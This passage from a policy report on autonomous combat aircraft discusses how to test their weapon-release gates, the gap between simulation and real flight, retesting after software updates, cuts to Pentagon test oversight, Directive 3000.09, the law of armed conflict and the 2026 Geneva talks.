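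A search that finds nothing doesn't give a bound on *p*. Lee and colleagues note that when a search fails, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed one. Testers therefore need random runs as well.

Some faults can be found without any simulated runs. The guidebook describes a 2023 case study in which experts examined an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after it had passed the mandatory safety reviews but before its test flights. They traced how each command could cause harm if it came too late, in the wrong order or not at all. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. Some handovers between human and software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to a person might not have been safe. A simulator built on the same assumptions could have produced thousands of clean runs without exposing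 either problem. But this kind of analysis depends heavily on who does it, and it doesn't produce a failure rate.

### Shots the aircraft should refuse

A release test should include engagements in which the correct result is not to fire. The table lists six such engagements and the correct outcome of each under the strict form of consent used earlier, which requires the operator to act again just before release.

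| Case | What testers do | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation expired | Deliver the operator's consent just after the deadline | The gate rejects and deletes the consent, returns to "armed but held" and tells the operator |
| Authorisation withdrawn | Withdraw it while the operator's consent is on its way | The withdrawal wins, whichever message arrives first, if it comes before the last moment at which a stop works |
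| Friendly or civil aircraft enters the area | Add an aircraft that nobody selected, close to the target | The CCA holds fire and suspends the permission until the operator has looked again |
| Target tracks swapped | Exchange the track numbers of the target and a friendly jet | The permission lapses, and the operator has to identify and select the target again |
| Link lost after consent | Cut the link between consent and release | The CCA holds fire, goes to "safe" after a preset time and doesn't fire when the link returns |
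| Conflicting orders from two operators | Have one operator authorise the shot and the other order a hold | The hold wins, the CCA tells both operators, and only the one in control can authorise again |

The lost link is the most debatable case, because a commander who expects jamming may want an approved shot to go ahead. The Directive can allow that, and it is a reasonable choice if the authorisation states it explicitly. Testers would then check that the shot stays within its limits on time, area and target. They can't judge whether the aircraft behaved correctly if nobody has decided what it should do.

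Each case needs a matching case in which the CCA should fire. If consent arrives two seconds after the deadline in one run, it should arrive two seconds before the deadline in another. Without the matching cases, a gate that always blocked release would pass every test.

The required number of runs applies to each case separately. To show that the gate mishandles fewer than 1 in 1,000 late consents, testers need 2,995 clean runs that each include a late consent. If late consents turned up in one ordinary run out of 200, collecting that many would take about 600,000 ordinary runs. Staging each of the six cases 2,995 times takes only 17,970 runs.

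A fault may also appear only when two conditions occur together, such as a stored late consent followed by a new authorisation. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations, but eight well-chosen runs can cover every yes-or-no combination for any two conditions. The manual lists this approach, combinatorial testing, among its methods. The eight runs could still miss a fault that depends on three conditions, or on two in a particular order.

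The guidebook recommends automating such tests, which it calls failure path testing, and repeating them after every change to the code. Each run should continue after the CCA refuses to fire, because a CCA that correctly holds fire and then shoots a minute later, when the link comes back, has failed.

### What the simulator leaves out

Simulated runs can bound the failure rate only in the simulator. If there is a 5% chance that the simulator lacks whatever triggers a serious fault, no number of clean runs will reduce that chance. The guidebook calls the difference between simulated and real conditions the "reality gap" and treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement.

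Some of the gap comes from simulators that supply information a real aircraft would have to find for itself. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a tightly scripted 2024 demonstration in which Anduril's small test jets intercepted a simulated fighter without being able to sense their surroundings. The company said developers had to write software for each possible problem, such as the drones losing contact with each other. This evidence about the software is old, but it illustrates why a run should include events the programmers didn't plan for.

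Small modelling errors can hide faults too. Suppose the simulated link always takes 0.5 seconds to deliver a message, while the real one averages 0.5 seconds but takes 3 seconds for one message in 1,000. The simulation would omit the slow messages, which are the most likely to miss a deadline. The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of simulated and real results as well as their averages.

This suggests that the few live shots an air force can afford are better used to correct the simulator than to estimate the failure rate. Ten launches without a failure put an upper bound of 26% on that rate, which is nearly useless, but they also produce thousands of measurements of delays, tracks and positions that testers can use to make the corrections.

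### Retesting after each update

A software update can make much of this evidence outdated. The Department of Defense's Directive requires testing of any change after a system's initial operational testing, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It calls for automating the tests where feasible and requires them to identify any new operating states.

When the Pentagon's operational test office directs it, each new or revised operating state also needs its own tests, and a change to the state transition matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system. In the illustrative table of six states, adding a "second attack" state would mean testing that state. Letting the aircraft go straight from "aborted" to "armed but held" could mean retesting the whole system, even though it adds no state. That seems right, because the change would remove the check on what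 caused the abort.

A retrained model may trigger neither of these rules. Updating the model that labels tracks "hostile" can change which targets the aircraft proposes without changing the states or the permitted changes between them. The general duty to test changes still applies, but "appropriate" testing can be interpreted in many ways. The manual helps by requiring programmes to set out in advance what will trigger new operational tests after a system enters service. It also expects testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

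With an update every two weeks, a programme would need 26 rounds of tests a year. Simulated runs can keep up with that, but live shots can't, because three launches per update would use 78 missiles a year. The Department of Defense's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), says that repeated development needs repeated testing.

Testers can save effort by running the old and new programs on 30,000 recorded engagements and examining only those where the outputs differ. Lee and colleagues' search can also look for encounters in which one system fails and another doesn't. From 2,700 starting points, it found 28 near-collisions that happened with ACAS X but not with the system it was replacing, and 39 that happened only with the older system. So ACAS X did worse in some encounters even though it was safer overall. A new version of a CCA's software could likewise make fewer mistakes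 in total but still make some that the old one didn't.

A separate gate would save the most work because its test results stay valid when an update changes only the mission software and not that software's connection to the gate. Testers would still have to recheck which targets the new software proposes.

### Who checks the tests?

One of the main findings of the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) was that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI nearly as rigorously as its other weapons, Federal News Network reported. The Academies called for immediate and sustained investment in testing, among other areas, according to *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023). The manual and both guidebooks, which came out later, fill part of the gap in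 guidance but don't provide simulators or staff.

The Pentagon has shrunk the office that is supposed to check the results. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation approves test plans for major programmes, sets standards for testing autonomous weapons and decides when the Directive's two extra retesting rules apply. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office in May 2025 to cut its staff by more than half. He argued that it did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons. Its oversight list later shrank by 99 programmes, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO.

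*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The Arms Control Association reports that the 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. But the Senate committee's defence bill would give the office the job of ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected.

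The office doesn't run most of the tests, so the services and companies can still do thousands of simulated shots without it. The danger is that nobody independent will ask whether the simulations included an airliner, or order new tests when an update changes the state transition matrix. Outsiders will also find it harder to ask, because the office had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

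## Which safeguards do law and policy require?

Most of the safeguards on a CCA come from Directive 3000.09, which is policy, not law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it as well as having to follow it. Changing them would be nearly as easy as halving the Pentagon's test office, which the defense secretary could do by order. The law of armed conflict is more binding, but it has no rules about consent buttons or logs. Congress worked on stricter rules for much of 2026, but none had become law by early December.

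### Who requires each safeguard

| Safeguard | US policy now | Senate committee's text for 2027 | Law of armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person selects the target | Required unless senior officials approve an autonomous system or an exemption applies | People must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" | No explicit rule, but people must try to verify the target |
| A person can stop the shot | Required for operator-supervised weapons; the rest need a way to deactivate functions | Required | Attackers must call off an attack once it is apparent that the target is wrong |
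| Records | The technology must be "auditable" | Required as far as practicable | No explicit rule |
| Testing | Required for every system | Would put test criteria into law | No explicit rule, but many states must review new weapons |

US law and policy do not ban weapons that select their own targets. The Air Force has promised stricter limits, but it could withdraw that promise on its own.

The Directive lets the Pentagon field an autonomous weapon that nobody can override, if senior officials approve it. It also requires clear procedures for deactivating every system's functions, and the Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show unintended behaviour. But switching off a faulty system is different from stopping one shot, and neither rule sets a time limit for deactivation.

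The Senate committee's text is firmer. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. The last requirement suits a crewed vehicle better than a CCA, which can't be controlled manually once its link has failed.

Rules on records leave most of the content to whoever writes the contract, as the Directive's single word "auditable" shows.

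Testing has the strongest backing in the Directive. The duty to test covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whichever route the Pentagon uses to buy them, so a programme can't avoid it by choosing a faster route. Testers have to look for unexpected behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software on new data. The Directive also makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". There seems to be no public threshold for CCA, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme's limit is one wrong shot in 1,000 engagements or one in a million.

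### The Pentagon's senior review

An autonomous weapon system needs approval from three Pentagon officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The policy chief and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The head of research joins them for the first, and the head of acquisition for the second.

Before development, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgment over the use of force, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for "risks to non-targets". They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before the system enters service, they need evidence that it meets these design requirements in realistic conditions. They also check that operators have adequate training and that someone will watch for changes in the data or surroundings that could cause failures.

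A CCA avoids both reviews if an operator selects the target in every mode. Officials are supposed to document that conclusion before development and again before service, but the Directive doesn't require them to publish it. If an update added a mode in which software selects targets within a set area, the aircraft would need review. A commander in the field also couldn't use that mode without approval, unless an exemption applied.

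The review requirement also has a gap for tests, because the Directive defines "fielding" as putting a weapon into operational use, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The Air Force could therefore fire a missile in an autonomous mode on a range before the later review.

It's hard to know how well the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to share information about specific weapons in the review process. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of approved weapons would show an enemy what to prepare for. A count of approvals and refusals would reveal much less, while still showing whether officials ever refuse approval.

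People inside the Pentagon have disagreed about what the review is for. According to Lawfare, some leaders treated the earlier version of the Directive as a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems. The 2023 version expanded it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group that advises programmes on whether they need approval. Supporters told Breaking Defense that these additions made the Directive a helpful guide for developers. Breaking Defense reported at the time that Michael Horowitz, whose office worked on the revision, called it "not a major policy change".

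### Exemptions and the waiver

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles already on operations
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming a radar

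The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles matters most for CCA. It would let a CCA protect itself or another CCA in a mode where software picks the targets and the operator can only veto them. Unlike the exemption for bases and crewed vehicles, it doesn't mention sudden or massed attacks. It covers only "materiel targets", or equipment, but these could include crewed enemy fighters, because the Directive relies on a Pentagon dictionary whose definition of "materiel" is broad enough to cover aircraft.

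A programme could therefore argue that a CCA needs no senior review to shoot down a piloted fighter that threatens it, and that a human veto is enough. That reading seems to stretch the word "defending", particularly if the fighter is 60 km away and hasn't fired. But the Directive doesn't rule it out, as an explicit limit to uncrewed targets would.

Under a broader waiver provision, any of the four officials who sit on the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The Directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. There is a fair case for allowing waivers, because if an enemy suddenly started jamming every communications link, crews might die while officials completed the reviews.

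A waiver removes only the senior review. Other parts of the Directive still require testing the weapon and reviewing its legality. But top officials use the senior review to check that the tests were good enough, so a weapon with a waiver could enter service without any of them having had to look at its tests.

Congress has so far addressed this only by requiring the Pentagon to report to it. The defence act for 2026 requires notice of waivers. Earlier acts require notice of any change to the Directive within 30 days, and annual reports until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed. A committee that objects to a waiver would have to persuade the Pentagon, get the programme's funding cut or get another law passed.

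### What Congress and the president did in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the presidential memorandum set a 90-day deadline, which fits the early September date given in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force. The Pentagon could have made changes without publishing them, since the notice it must give Congress doesn't have to be public.

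In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own rules into the defence bill for 2027. Its text would put the existing senior review into law, which may be its most important effect because a new Directive could no longer abolish the review. The text would also bar AI and autonomy from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Most of this language came from Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it. In the same text, the committee urges the Pentagon to make full use of autonomous weapons.

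*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the aim of Senator Kelly's provision as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would help to identify who answers for a mistake, but it wouldn't necessarily require a person to pick the target. A commander can accept full responsibility for everything a CCA shoots within a defined block of airspace without having selected any of the targets.

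The bill's supporters had reasons to prefer a law to a promise. Field (2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. Others thought the proposals too weak. In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include robust limits in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

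The House passed its version on 22 July. The Senate hadn't passed one, so negotiators worked from its committee's text. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated bill on 8 December. None of the new rules on autonomous weapons was law in early December. Negotiators can weaken or drop a committee's clauses, so the committee's June wording is better evidence of what senators wanted than of what the Pentagon will have to do.

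The negotiated bill addresses the test office. The contents list in the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". That may be a response to the office removing its public reports from its website.

### The law of armed conflict

Three duties apply to any attack by a CCA, regardless of Pentagon policy. Distinction allows attacks only on military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires people to do what is feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

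Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these duties most fully. Much of its rule on precautions is addressed to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people, so software can help them meet the duty but can't take it over.

The duty to cancel an attack is the closest the law comes to requiring a veto. It applies only when the problem becomes "apparent", and with a CCA it may be unclear who it must be apparent to. Suppose an airliner appears close to the target one minute after the pilot approves the attack, and the CCA's sensors detect it while the pilot is looking elsewhere. A gate that suspends the permission whenever an aircraft other than the selected target comes close would respond to what the sensors detect, but it would not settle the legal question.

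Leaving the moment of launch to software can also affect proportionality. A jet at 900 km/h covers 45 km in three minutes. If the pilot approves the attack while the target is over the sea, the target may be over a town when the software fires, and the wreckage will fall there. The pilot will then have assessed civilian harm for a different place. The authorisation can prevent this by limiting the area where the missile may hit, with a margin for where the wreckage may fall.

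Most of the Protocol's rules on attacks protect civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, it adds a less detailed duty to take "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses. A passenger airliner is still protected, but the Protocol gives little guidance on how much checking is enough before firing at a track beyond visual range.

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, China and Russia have joined the Protocol, but the United States and Turkey haven't. The United States accepts the main duties as customary law and reviews its weapons under its own policy.

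Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method, a test or an outside check, and states don't have to publish the results of their reviews. It also doesn't specify how much a weapon's software has to change before the weapon counts as new. A state could therefore comply by examining 30,000 simulated engagements or by reading only the manufacturer's description of the weapon.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. In recent years, a group of government experts has worked on a draft text. Before the November conference, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) explained that states would consider what could form the basis of a future instrument.

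A 2025 version of the draft covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed ways to achieve it, including limits on the types of target and on an operation's area, duration and scale. These limits closely resemble the terms of an authorisation. The draft would have covered a CCA operating under a box authorisation, but probably not one whose operator selects each target.

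The Review Conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, the seven countries wanted to finish a binding treaty within a year, and more than 100 states supported a new law. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

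Accounts differ on who objected. The Guardian names Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both Russia and the United States. ABC News reports that activists accused both of blocking stronger language but complained mostly about Russia. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the outcome a "significant achievement". It keeps the major military powers in the talks, and a treaty they refused to join wouldn't bind their aircraft. But the document that the new mandate produces in 2028 could have no legal force.

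The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has called for binding rules since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area, duration and scale, and on use where civilians are present. It also wants effective human supervision, with time to intervene and deactivate the weapon.

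The Red Cross defines autonomous weapons slightly differently from the Pentagon. It describes an autonomous weapon as one that fires when its sensors match something to a general target profile, so the user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. By this definition, a CCA sent to shoot down one named track is probably not autonomous, because a person chose the target. But the user still doesn't know the precise time or place of the strike, which is part of what worries the Red Cross. If two tracks swap labels before the software fires, the user no longer knows the target either.

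### What other governments have said

British policy uses wording similar to the Geneva draft's. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rules for dependable AI, repeats a 2022 policy's requirement for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under the 2022 policy, this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits that people set beforehand. A British CCA could therefore choose its own targets within such limits and still meet the requirement. These are internal rules, which the ministry can amend.

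Australia emphasises the controls that come before a weapon is fired. Its 2019 paper for the Geneva talks described a "system of control" that runs from design and legal review through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after use. A person's decision at the moment of firing is one control among many. This approach can help prevent accidents, since the Muavenet and Tornado might have survived if somebody had got an earlier stage right. But a government can point to many stages of control even when none of them covers a particular mistake. The MQ-28 test in December 2025 was stricter than the paper requires, because an operator authorised the shot after the aircraft had moved into position.

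China has supported a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. Its papers list five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it can evolve beyond what people expect. A weapon seems to need all five to be banned, so an aircraft with a working stop command would be outside the ban even if it chose every target itself and gave its operator two seconds to object.

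Russia has argued that existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how people control its weapons. It has accepted that human control matters and listed ways to provide it, such as limits on targets and time. Its main disagreement with the seven countries is therefore over whether anyone outside a state should be able to check that state's human control of its weapons.

Turkey's diplomats have spoken in favour of human control, but the country doesn't seem to have published a national policy as detailed as the Directive or JSP 936. When the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, Turkey and China abstained, Russia voted against, and Britain, Australia and the United States voted in favour. The lack of detail matters more since the Kizilelma test, because neither Turkey's policy nor the accounts of that test make clear who has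 to authorise a shot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Directive's central requirement is that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch considers the phrase too vague and wants a treaty that requires meaningful human control. US officials have defended the flexibility, saying at the Geneva talks that the right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Tan argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

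A CCA that chooses when to fire is a good test of all these views. An operator might select one enemy bomber and give the CCA 20 minutes to shoot it down. The bomber can fly 300 km in that time, and the operator may be busy with something else when the CCA fires.

Human Rights Watch's complaint is convincing. The phrase doesn't help anyone decide whether a gap of 20 minutes between a human's choice and the launch is appropriate, or an hour. The CCA is also exempt from the senior review because it is semi-autonomous, and the Air Force can largely decide what "appropriate" means for its own aircraft. But "meaningful human control" isn't obviously clearer, since someone would still have to determine whether a choice made 20 minutes before a launch gives meaningful control over it.

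Defenders of a flexible standard are right that no single time limit between human consent and weapons launch would work everywhere. Twenty minutes might be safe over an ocean with no airliners or friendly jets for hundreds of kilometres, while 20 seconds might be too long near a busy air route. Over the ocean, a rule requiring fresh consent before every launch would prevent few mistakes, and jamming would block some good shots. But flexibility is useful only if someone works out the limits for each setting and writes them down, because otherwise anything the aircraft does could count as meeting the standard.

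Sharper definitions would help classify weapons, but they wouldn't determine how long an operator's permission should last. If the Pentagon defined "activated", it would be clearer whether an operator's choice of target after take-off counts as further human input. The Pentagon could also decide that choosing the moment of launch makes a weapon autonomous. Many CCA shots would then need senior approval, and so might some homing missiles that wait for a target to come within range.

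The Senate committee's approach is more useful for this aircraft because it lists what a designer must provide, such as supervision and a way to intervene. An operator has much more control if they can see the bomber and call off the attack throughout the 20 minutes. The remaining weakness is that the aircraft may still be authorised to attack after a lost link ends supervision. Congress or the Pentagon could fix this by requiring every authorisation to state how long it remains valid without contact.
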